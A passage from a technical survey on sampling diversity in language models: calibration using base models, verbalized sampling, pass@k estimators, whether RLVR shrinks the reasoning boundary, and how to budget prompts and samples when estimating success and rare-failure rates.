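If training has removed the variety from a model's samples, the base model may still have it. *BaseCal* (2026) uses the base model to compute the probability of the tuned model's answer. In three model families, the tuned models were worse calibrated than their base models. In OLMo 2, whose developers released models from several stages of training, every kind of post-training made calibration worse. *SupportCal* (2026) uses the base model as a reference for choosing a temperature, so it doesn't need questions with known answers.

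Results on reasoning models are less encouraging. Zollo and colleagues found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated in their tests. One problem is that reinforcement learning may have taught the model to solve a problem reliably, in which case the variation in the base model's answers overstates the trained model's uncertainty. Sampling from the base model is most useful for factual questions that later training did not address, and it is possible only if the developer has released the base model's weights.

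### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized sampling* asks a model for a list of answers with probabilities in a single response. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reproduces a prompt that asks for a set number of responses sampled at random from the full distribution, each with an estimated probability between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the model lists five jokes about coffee and a program draws one according to the stated probabilities. A model that tells the same joke every time when asked for one can still list five different jokes, because a repetitive list would be an unlikely response to that request.

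According to Liu, verbalized sampling recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity in the 2025 paper that introduced it. Asking for probabilities in the prompt may add little, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers per question, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 93.8 percent of the targets with verbalized sampling and 92.4 percent with the plain request. GPT-4o covered 87.2 percent with verbalized sampling and 92.8 percent with the plain request.

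Variety in a list is also poor evidence of doubt. A model asked to name five candidates for the capital of France has to include four wrong ones. If each entry counts equally, semantic entropy is 1.61 nats for every question. Weighting the entries by their stated probabilities avoids this. With 0.96 for Paris and 0.01 for each of the others, the entropy is 0.22 nats. But those probabilities are stated confidences, which tend to cluster at a few high values and can remain high when the answer is wrong. Verbalized sampling may help to find alternatives worth checking, but measures of diversity don't show whether it detects errors.

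### Training models to disagree when they are wrong

Developers can also try to keep useful variety during training. Li, Dai and Li fine-tuned three models on several wordings of each correct answer, then used DPO to favour varied lists over repetitive ones. Semantic entropy's AUROC, averaged over three models and three datasets, rose from 0.712 to 0.761. Ordinary fine-tuning on single answers raised it to 0.736, so about half the gain did not depend on the varied wordings. The experiment also shows that DPO need not make answers uniform, since its effect depends on which responses it is trained to favour.

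*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) builds the same aim into RLVR by adding a reward that encourages correct responses to be similar in meaning and wrong ones to differ from each other. A reward for correctness alone gives ten different wrong answers the same score as ten identical ones.

If retraining is impossible, an evaluator can compare different models. *CoE* (2026) adds disagreement between models to the semantic entropy within each one, because each model can answer consistently even when their answers differ. This can expose an error that only one model makes, but it will miss an error that they all learned from similar data.

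## Pass@k and other estimates from repeated samples

Repeated samples also show how often a model succeeds. Much of the debate over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities rests on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses to a question is correct. If each response is correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over its questions, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy under sampling.

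### The estimator

The evaluator doesn't know $p$. Using the observed share of correct responses in its place gives a result that is too low on average when $k$ is above 1, because the formula curves downward in $p$. Most papers instead use an estimator that Mark Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for code generation. The evaluator draws $N$ responses, with $N$ at least as large as $k$, counts the correct ones, $c$, and computes

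$$1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

The ratio is the share of all possible sets of $k$ responses that contain no correct one. With 10 responses, 2 of them correct, and $k = 5$, 56 of the 252 possible sets contain no correct response, so the estimate is 0.78. Putting the observed share of correct responses, 0.2, into the first formula gives 0.67. The estimator is unbiased because every set of $k$ responses is a fair sample of $k$ attempts. But at $k = N$, a question counts as 1 if any response was correct and 0 otherwise, so a single lucky response can change its score from 0 to 1.

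### How the curves cross

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems with probability 0.1. After reinforcement learning, the model always solves one and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 0.10 to 0.50, but pass@64 falls from 0.999 to 0.50. The base model has the higher pass@k whenever k is at least seven.

The trained model is clearly better for someone who asks once, but the base model is better for someone who can check 64 answers and keep a correct one. It is harder to tell whether the trained model has lost an ability. If its chance of solving the second problem were 0.001 instead of zero, pass@64 would be 0.53 and pass@10,000 would be almost 1. With 64 samples, an evaluator could hardly distinguish a solution that has become rare from one that has disappeared.

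### The case that RLVR adds no new ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports such crossings in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The study compared RLVR models with their starting models, drawing up to 1,024 responses per question. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 samples.

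They also followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B. The test problems come from the same collection as the training problems, and MATH500 is a separate benchmark.

| Training steps | Test, pass@1 (%) | Test, pass@256 (%) | MATH500, pass@1 (%) | MATH500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

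Most of the gain in test accuracy came in the first 150 steps, while most of the drop in pass@256 came later. The early drop is too small to support a general rule. In the same paper's comparison of six algorithms, three ended with slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the test problems.

Yue and colleagues then compared the problems each model had solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a block of programming problems, the starting model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, though this test used only two problems. Yue and colleagues infer that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new reasoning abilities. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions scored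 higher than its base model across the whole pass@k curve.

These results are good evidence that the tested training runs made few new problems solvable within the sampling budget, but weaker evidence about ability. If the budget is large enough, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and one that solves it every time both count as able to solve it, although the second may have learned a great deal. If the budget is small, a model can appear to have lost an ability when its correct solutions have only become rare.

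### Matching the entropy

To test whether low entropy explains the loss, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, the match required a temperature of 0.9, which raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They conclude that lower entropy contributes to the loss but does not fully explain it.

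The experiment shows that flattening the distribution evenly does not restore the lost solutions, but it does not rule out narrowing as the cause, because the same average entropy can be spread over different choices. Suppose a solution depends on one early choice that the base model makes 2 percent of the time and the trained model makes 0.01 percent of the time, both at a temperature of 0.6. If there is only one alternative, raising the trained model's temperature to 0.9 increases its rate to about 0.2 percent. At 256 samples, the trained model's chance of finding the solution rises from 2.5 to 42 percent, compared with 99 percent for the base model. The extra entropy may be in the wording elsewhere in the response. Token entropy is also a poor guide to the variety of answers, as the results for ProRL and DAPO-32B showed.

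Truncation also complicates the comparison. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling with a cut-off of 0.95. If the program applies a temperature of 0.6 before the cut-off, as is usual, a token with an original probability of 14 percent and a single rival drops below 5 percent. The cut-off then removes that token, so it never appears, however many samples are drawn. The cut-off applies to both models but removes more alternatives from the one whose distribution has already narrowed. Repeating the matched-entropy test without truncation would show how much of the remaining gap truncation causes.

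### Correct answers by guessing

Many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a large $k$ gives a model many chances to guess. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) examines a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. The base model reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 samples, but picking one of the 30 values at random would reach 0.9998 with just 256.

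They propose reporting Cover@$\tau$, the share of questions $G(\tau)$ that the model solves with probability at least $\tau$. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this quantity:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

At $k = 256$, 92 percent of the weight lies on success rates below 0.01, so pass@256 depends mostly on whether a model solves each question even rarely. On five problem sets that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 14.9 percent of questions at least a fifth of the time and 1.1 percent at least four-fifths of the time. After GRPO, these shares rose to 22.7 and 12.0 percent.

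Cover@$\tau$ describes reliability better, but it doesn't settle the argument about ability. In the two-problem example, Cover@0.2 rises from 0 to 0.5 only because the trained model has moved its successes onto one problem. A large $k$ favours models with varied outputs, while a high $\tau$ favours sharpened ones. Reporting the whole curve avoids choosing between them. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a $k$ between 2 and 32 to limit guessing, but a valid solution that the model produces with probability 0.01 would be absent from 72 percent of 32-sample batches.

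Another approach is to check the reasoning as well as the final answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) count a response as correct only if its final answer is right and a language model approves its chain of thought. By this measure, called CoT-Pass@k, DAPO-Qwen-32B beat its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024. Wen and colleagues conclude that ordinary pass@k had hidden an improvement in reasoning.

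The conclusion depends on the judge. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested the measure by inserting errors into solutions. Two newer judge models approved far fewer solutions when the final answer was wrong, but approved more again when the same wrong answer appeared consistently throughout the chain. The judges mostly checked whether the chain and the answer agreed, and did not reliably detect errors in the steps. A trained model that writes more consistent chains could therefore score higher without reasoning better. A large $k$ also increases the effect of a judge's mistakes. If 3 percent of a model's responses reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and the judge wrongly approves one in ten of these, the model passes 95 percent of the time with 1,024 samples.

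Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole crossing. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess would have to pass every test. They also read the reasoning chains behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On filtered AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These samples are small, but they show that many of the base model's rare successes were real solutions.

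### Problems gained and lost during training

A fall in average pass@k can hide newly solved problems if the model loses even more old ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes counting a model's reasoning boundary as expanded if previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of samples. This criterion detects those gains, but it can't distinguish new ability from a shift in probability. If a solution's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.02, its pass@256 rises from 0.23 to 0.99, although the base model could already produce it.

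*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan et al., 2026) tracked individual problems in this way. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 math problems, with eight responses per problem in each pass. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

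They attribute this to overtraining. If one of eight responses to a problem is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which makes pass@256 practically 1. Further training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the distribution of responses. An estimate from eight responses is rough. A problem with a true success rate of 0.01 produces at least one success in 8 percent of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only 0.92. Even so, most of the possible gain at 256 samples lies in problems with no successes among the eight responses.

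On three benchmarks outside the training data, the base model failed all 256 attempts at 265 problems. After the full training run, the model solved 38 of these problems at least once, but it failed 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

Sampling noise can produce both kinds of change. If a problem's success rate stayed the same and the two batches of 256 contain $c$ correct responses in total, the chance that all of them fall in the later batch is

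$$\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c}$$

This probability is 0.5 for one correct response and 0.03 for five. Of the 38 gains, 21 were based on a single correct response and only 3 on five or more. Of the 152 losses, 61 were based on one and 32 on five or more. Noise alone would make gains and losses equally common, so the loss of coverage is clearly real. The evidence for newly acquired abilities is much weaker, though 70 of the 265 problems were solvable early in training, and some of these gains later disappeared.

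An experiment by Yuan and colleagues provides better evidence about the cause. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes could lower it. But when all eight attempts failed, every reward was negative, so each update moved probability from the sampled wrong responses to other responses. Jin and colleagues found that training only on tokens with non-positive advantages produced the highest entropy in their comparison. The gain in pass@256 may therefore come from wider sampling rather than new ability.

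Their proposed method gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves and skips those it solves at least half the time. On OlympiadBench, it raised pass@1 from 28.5 to 37.1 percent and left pass@256 at the base model's 78.5 percent. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm lowered pass@256 to 68.7 percent. Accuracy can therefore rise substantially without a loss of coverage, at least up to 256 samples.

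In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model solves rarely, but often enough to produce a correct response within 256 samples. If the success rate on a problem is 0.01, a group of eight responses contains no correct one 92 percent of the time. GRPO gets no direct signal from such a group, while updates on other problems can make the rare solution even less likely. Zhou's remedy applies ordinary GRPO to a problem only if at least one of eight base-model responses is correct, and otherwise keeps the model close to its base distribution.

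The paper reports a pass@256 of 73.0 percent for this method, 68.3 for GRPO and 69.1 for the base model, but these numbers need checking. It presents its base model and first GRPO run as its own measurements, yet their pass@1 and pass@256 values match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both benchmarks. It also reports that GRPO lost 654 rarely solved problems on average but only 201 problems overall, which is impossible if both counts cover the same set. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but the paper provides little independent evidence for it until someone resolves these discrepancies.

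### A theorem about shared strategies

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (not the author of *The Alignment Tax*), argues that the loss is unavoidable under certain conditions. In the model, training shifts probability between a fixed set of strategies that all problems share. If strategy $j$ has probability $w_j$ and solves problem $x$ with probability $q_{xj}$, the success rate on that problem is

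$$p_x = \sum_j w_j\,q_{xj}$$

Suppose strategy A solves only the first two of three problems and strategy B solves only the third. A model that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 0.50 and a pass@2 of 0.75. Training that raises A's share to 90 percent lifts pass@1 to 0.63, but it lowers the third problem's success rate from 0.5 to 0.1 and pass@2 to 0.72. Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problem that no other strategy solves, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. The base model can overtake the trained one at large $k$ only if success rates also fall on the hardest problems.

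The theorem explains how sharpening can produce a crossing, but it can't show that RLVR adds no ability. It assumes that the strategies never improve, that no new ones appear, and that the model can't learn to use A on the first two problems and B on the third. The last assumption is unrealistic because real models read the question before they choose an approach. Liu also proves that the crossing cannot occur in an idealized model where each problem has its own separate distribution over strategies.

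### When the trained model's lead grows with k

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, report the opposite pattern in a model that searches for information. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions and tested it on three kinds of task. In "bridge" questions, the model needs the result of one search to know what to search for next. They introduced PASS@$(k,T)$, which is pass@k with up to $T$ rounds of searching per attempt. This separates the benefit of more attempts from the benefit of more rounds within one attempt.

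On 100 bridge questions with up to five rounds, the base model scored slightly higher with one attempt (0.363 against 0.335), but the trained model scored higher with 64 attempts (0.81 against 0.77). The trained model's lead at 64 attempts depends on only six questions, five that only it solved and one that only the base model solved. If neither model had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur 22 percent of the time.

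Zhai and colleagues say that the trained model solved problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Sixty-four failures by the base model can't establish this, since a model with a success rate of 0.02 on a problem has a 27 percent chance of failing 64 times in a row. Under their definition, a problem is within a model's abilities if the model's success rate on it is above zero. A language model gives every token some probability, so almost any problem would meet this definition unless sampling is truncated.

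The trained model's searches had not collapsed. Over 64 attempts, it used an average of 45.5 different sequences of search queries per question, compared with 40.1 for the base model. A model given supervised fine-tuning on the same questions averaged 14.7 and solved only 73 of the bridge questions. A slightly wider distribution would explain the lower accuracy on one attempt and the higher coverage over many. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a reweighting of strategies that the base model already had. Their experiment shows that reinforcement learning does not always reduce coverage, but it does not show that the model learned a new skill.

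A model's internal representations may provide evidence that sampling can't. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves behaviour by changing the final output distribution, without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. This supports the view of Yue and colleagues, though only for arithmetic reasoning.

### What the samples measure

Entropy collapse does not bias the estimates. If a model has a 40 percent chance of answering correctly with a given prompt, temperature, cut-off and length limit, the share of correct samples will average 40 percent, however narrow the distribution is. The pass@k estimator also remains unbiased. Evaluators make a mistake when they treat these numbers as a limit on what the model could do with another prompt, other settings or more training.

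In *It Takes 8 Tokens*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a model solved more problems in repeated attempts when they inserted a few tokens from a weaker model into its answers. They tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed in four attempts. With eight ordinary attempts, it solved 18.1 percent of them. With eight attempts in which it wrote 50 tokens, received 8 tokens from the weaker model and then finished the answer itself, it solved 23.2 percent. Inserting 16 tokens gave 26.6 percent, and inserting 32 gave 24.3 percent.

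The percentages fit a set of 177 problems, so the 8-token version solved about nine more than ordinary sampling. The difference is modest, but the model still had to complete each solution. Its ordinary samples had understated what it could do after a small change to its reasoning. Wang and colleagues then trained the model on the short segments that led to correct answers. Its average accuracy across five benchmarks reached 64.2 percent, compared with 62.3 percent after GRPO with the same number of samples.

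The rule for extracting an answer can also affect scores. Yuan and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, which raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. Part of what RLVR appears to teach may therefore be where to put the answer. Drawing more samples under one set of conditions only makes the estimate for those conditions more precise, so to estimate what a model could do, an evaluator has to vary the prompt and the settings, and ideally train the model briefly on the task.

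### More prompts or more samples

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between testing more prompts and drawing more responses to each. Suppose the evaluator draws $n$ prompts at random from the kind of use that matters and samples $k$ responses to each. Prompt $i$ has a true success rate $p_i$ and an observed rate $\hat p_i$. For a fixed prompt, the variance of $\hat p_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)/k$. The success rates also vary between prompts, and the law of total variance adds the two parts:

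$$\text{Var}(\hat p_i) = \text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{k}$$

The overall estimate averages $n$ independent values of this kind, so its variance is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\text{between}}{n} + \frac{\text{within}}{nk}$$

where "between" is $\text{Var}(p_i)$ and "within" is $\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$. More samples per prompt shrink only the second term.

If the average success rate is $\mu$, the variance within prompts and the variance between prompts always add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$. So if a model becomes more consistent on each prompt at the same accuracy, the variance within prompts falls and the variance between them rises. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern on Minerva, where RLVR made success rates near 0 and near 1 more common.

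The table gives the standard error (the square root of the variance) of the estimated average success rate for two models that each have a true average of 0.5. The varied model has a success rate of 0.4 on half of the prompts and 0.6 on the other half, while the collapsed model's rates are 0.01 and 0.99.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Varied model (points) | Collapsed model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
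| 100 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 64 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 6,400 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For the collapsed model, 63 extra samples per prompt barely improve the estimate. Generating the same number of responses from 6,400 different prompts, one for each, makes it about eight times as precise.

New prompts cost more than new samples if someone has to write and check them. If a prompt costs $C_p$ and a response costs $C_s$, minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives

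$$k = \sqrt{\frac{\text{within}}{\text{between}}\cdot\frac{C_p}{C_s}}$$

If a prompt costs 100 times as much as a response, the best number of samples per prompt is about 49 for the varied model and 2 for the collapsed one.

This assumes that the evaluator wants to generalize to new prompts. If the evaluator only wants to measure performance on the questions in a fixed benchmark, the "between" term drops out, and a few samples per question are enough for a collapsed model. It also assumes that the prompts are independent. A hundred rewordings of one question may all get the same answer, so they can provide far less information than a hundred independent prompts.

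### Rare failures

The same reasoning applies to failures that an evaluator hopes never to see, such as a model deleting a user's files. If a failure has probability $p$, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

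No failures in 10,000 independent trials therefore put the rate below about 0.03 percent.

Suppose the 10,000 trials are 100 responses to each of 100 prompts, and the model always fails on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest. There is a 37 percent chance that the test includes no prompts the model fails on and so finds no failures, even though the true failure rate of 1 percent is more than 30 times the supposed limit. With one response to each of 10,000 different prompts, the chance of finding no failures is practically zero.

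If a model gives $k$ responses to each of $n$ prompts and none fail, the limit $3/(nk)$ is valid only if every prompt has the same failure rate. The limit $3/n$ is valid however the failures are distributed across prompts, because $(1-p_i)^k$ is at most $1-p_i$. For a collapsed model, the evaluator should use $3/n$, which is 3 percent in the example.

Both limits apply only to prompts drawn in the same way and sampled at the same settings. Top-p sampling can remove a harmful action during testing, and the action can reappear when a developer deploys the model without the cut-off. A low average failure rate also doesn't limit how often the model fails for a user who searches for prompts that cause failures. In a collapsed model, a user who finds one such prompt may get the failure every time.
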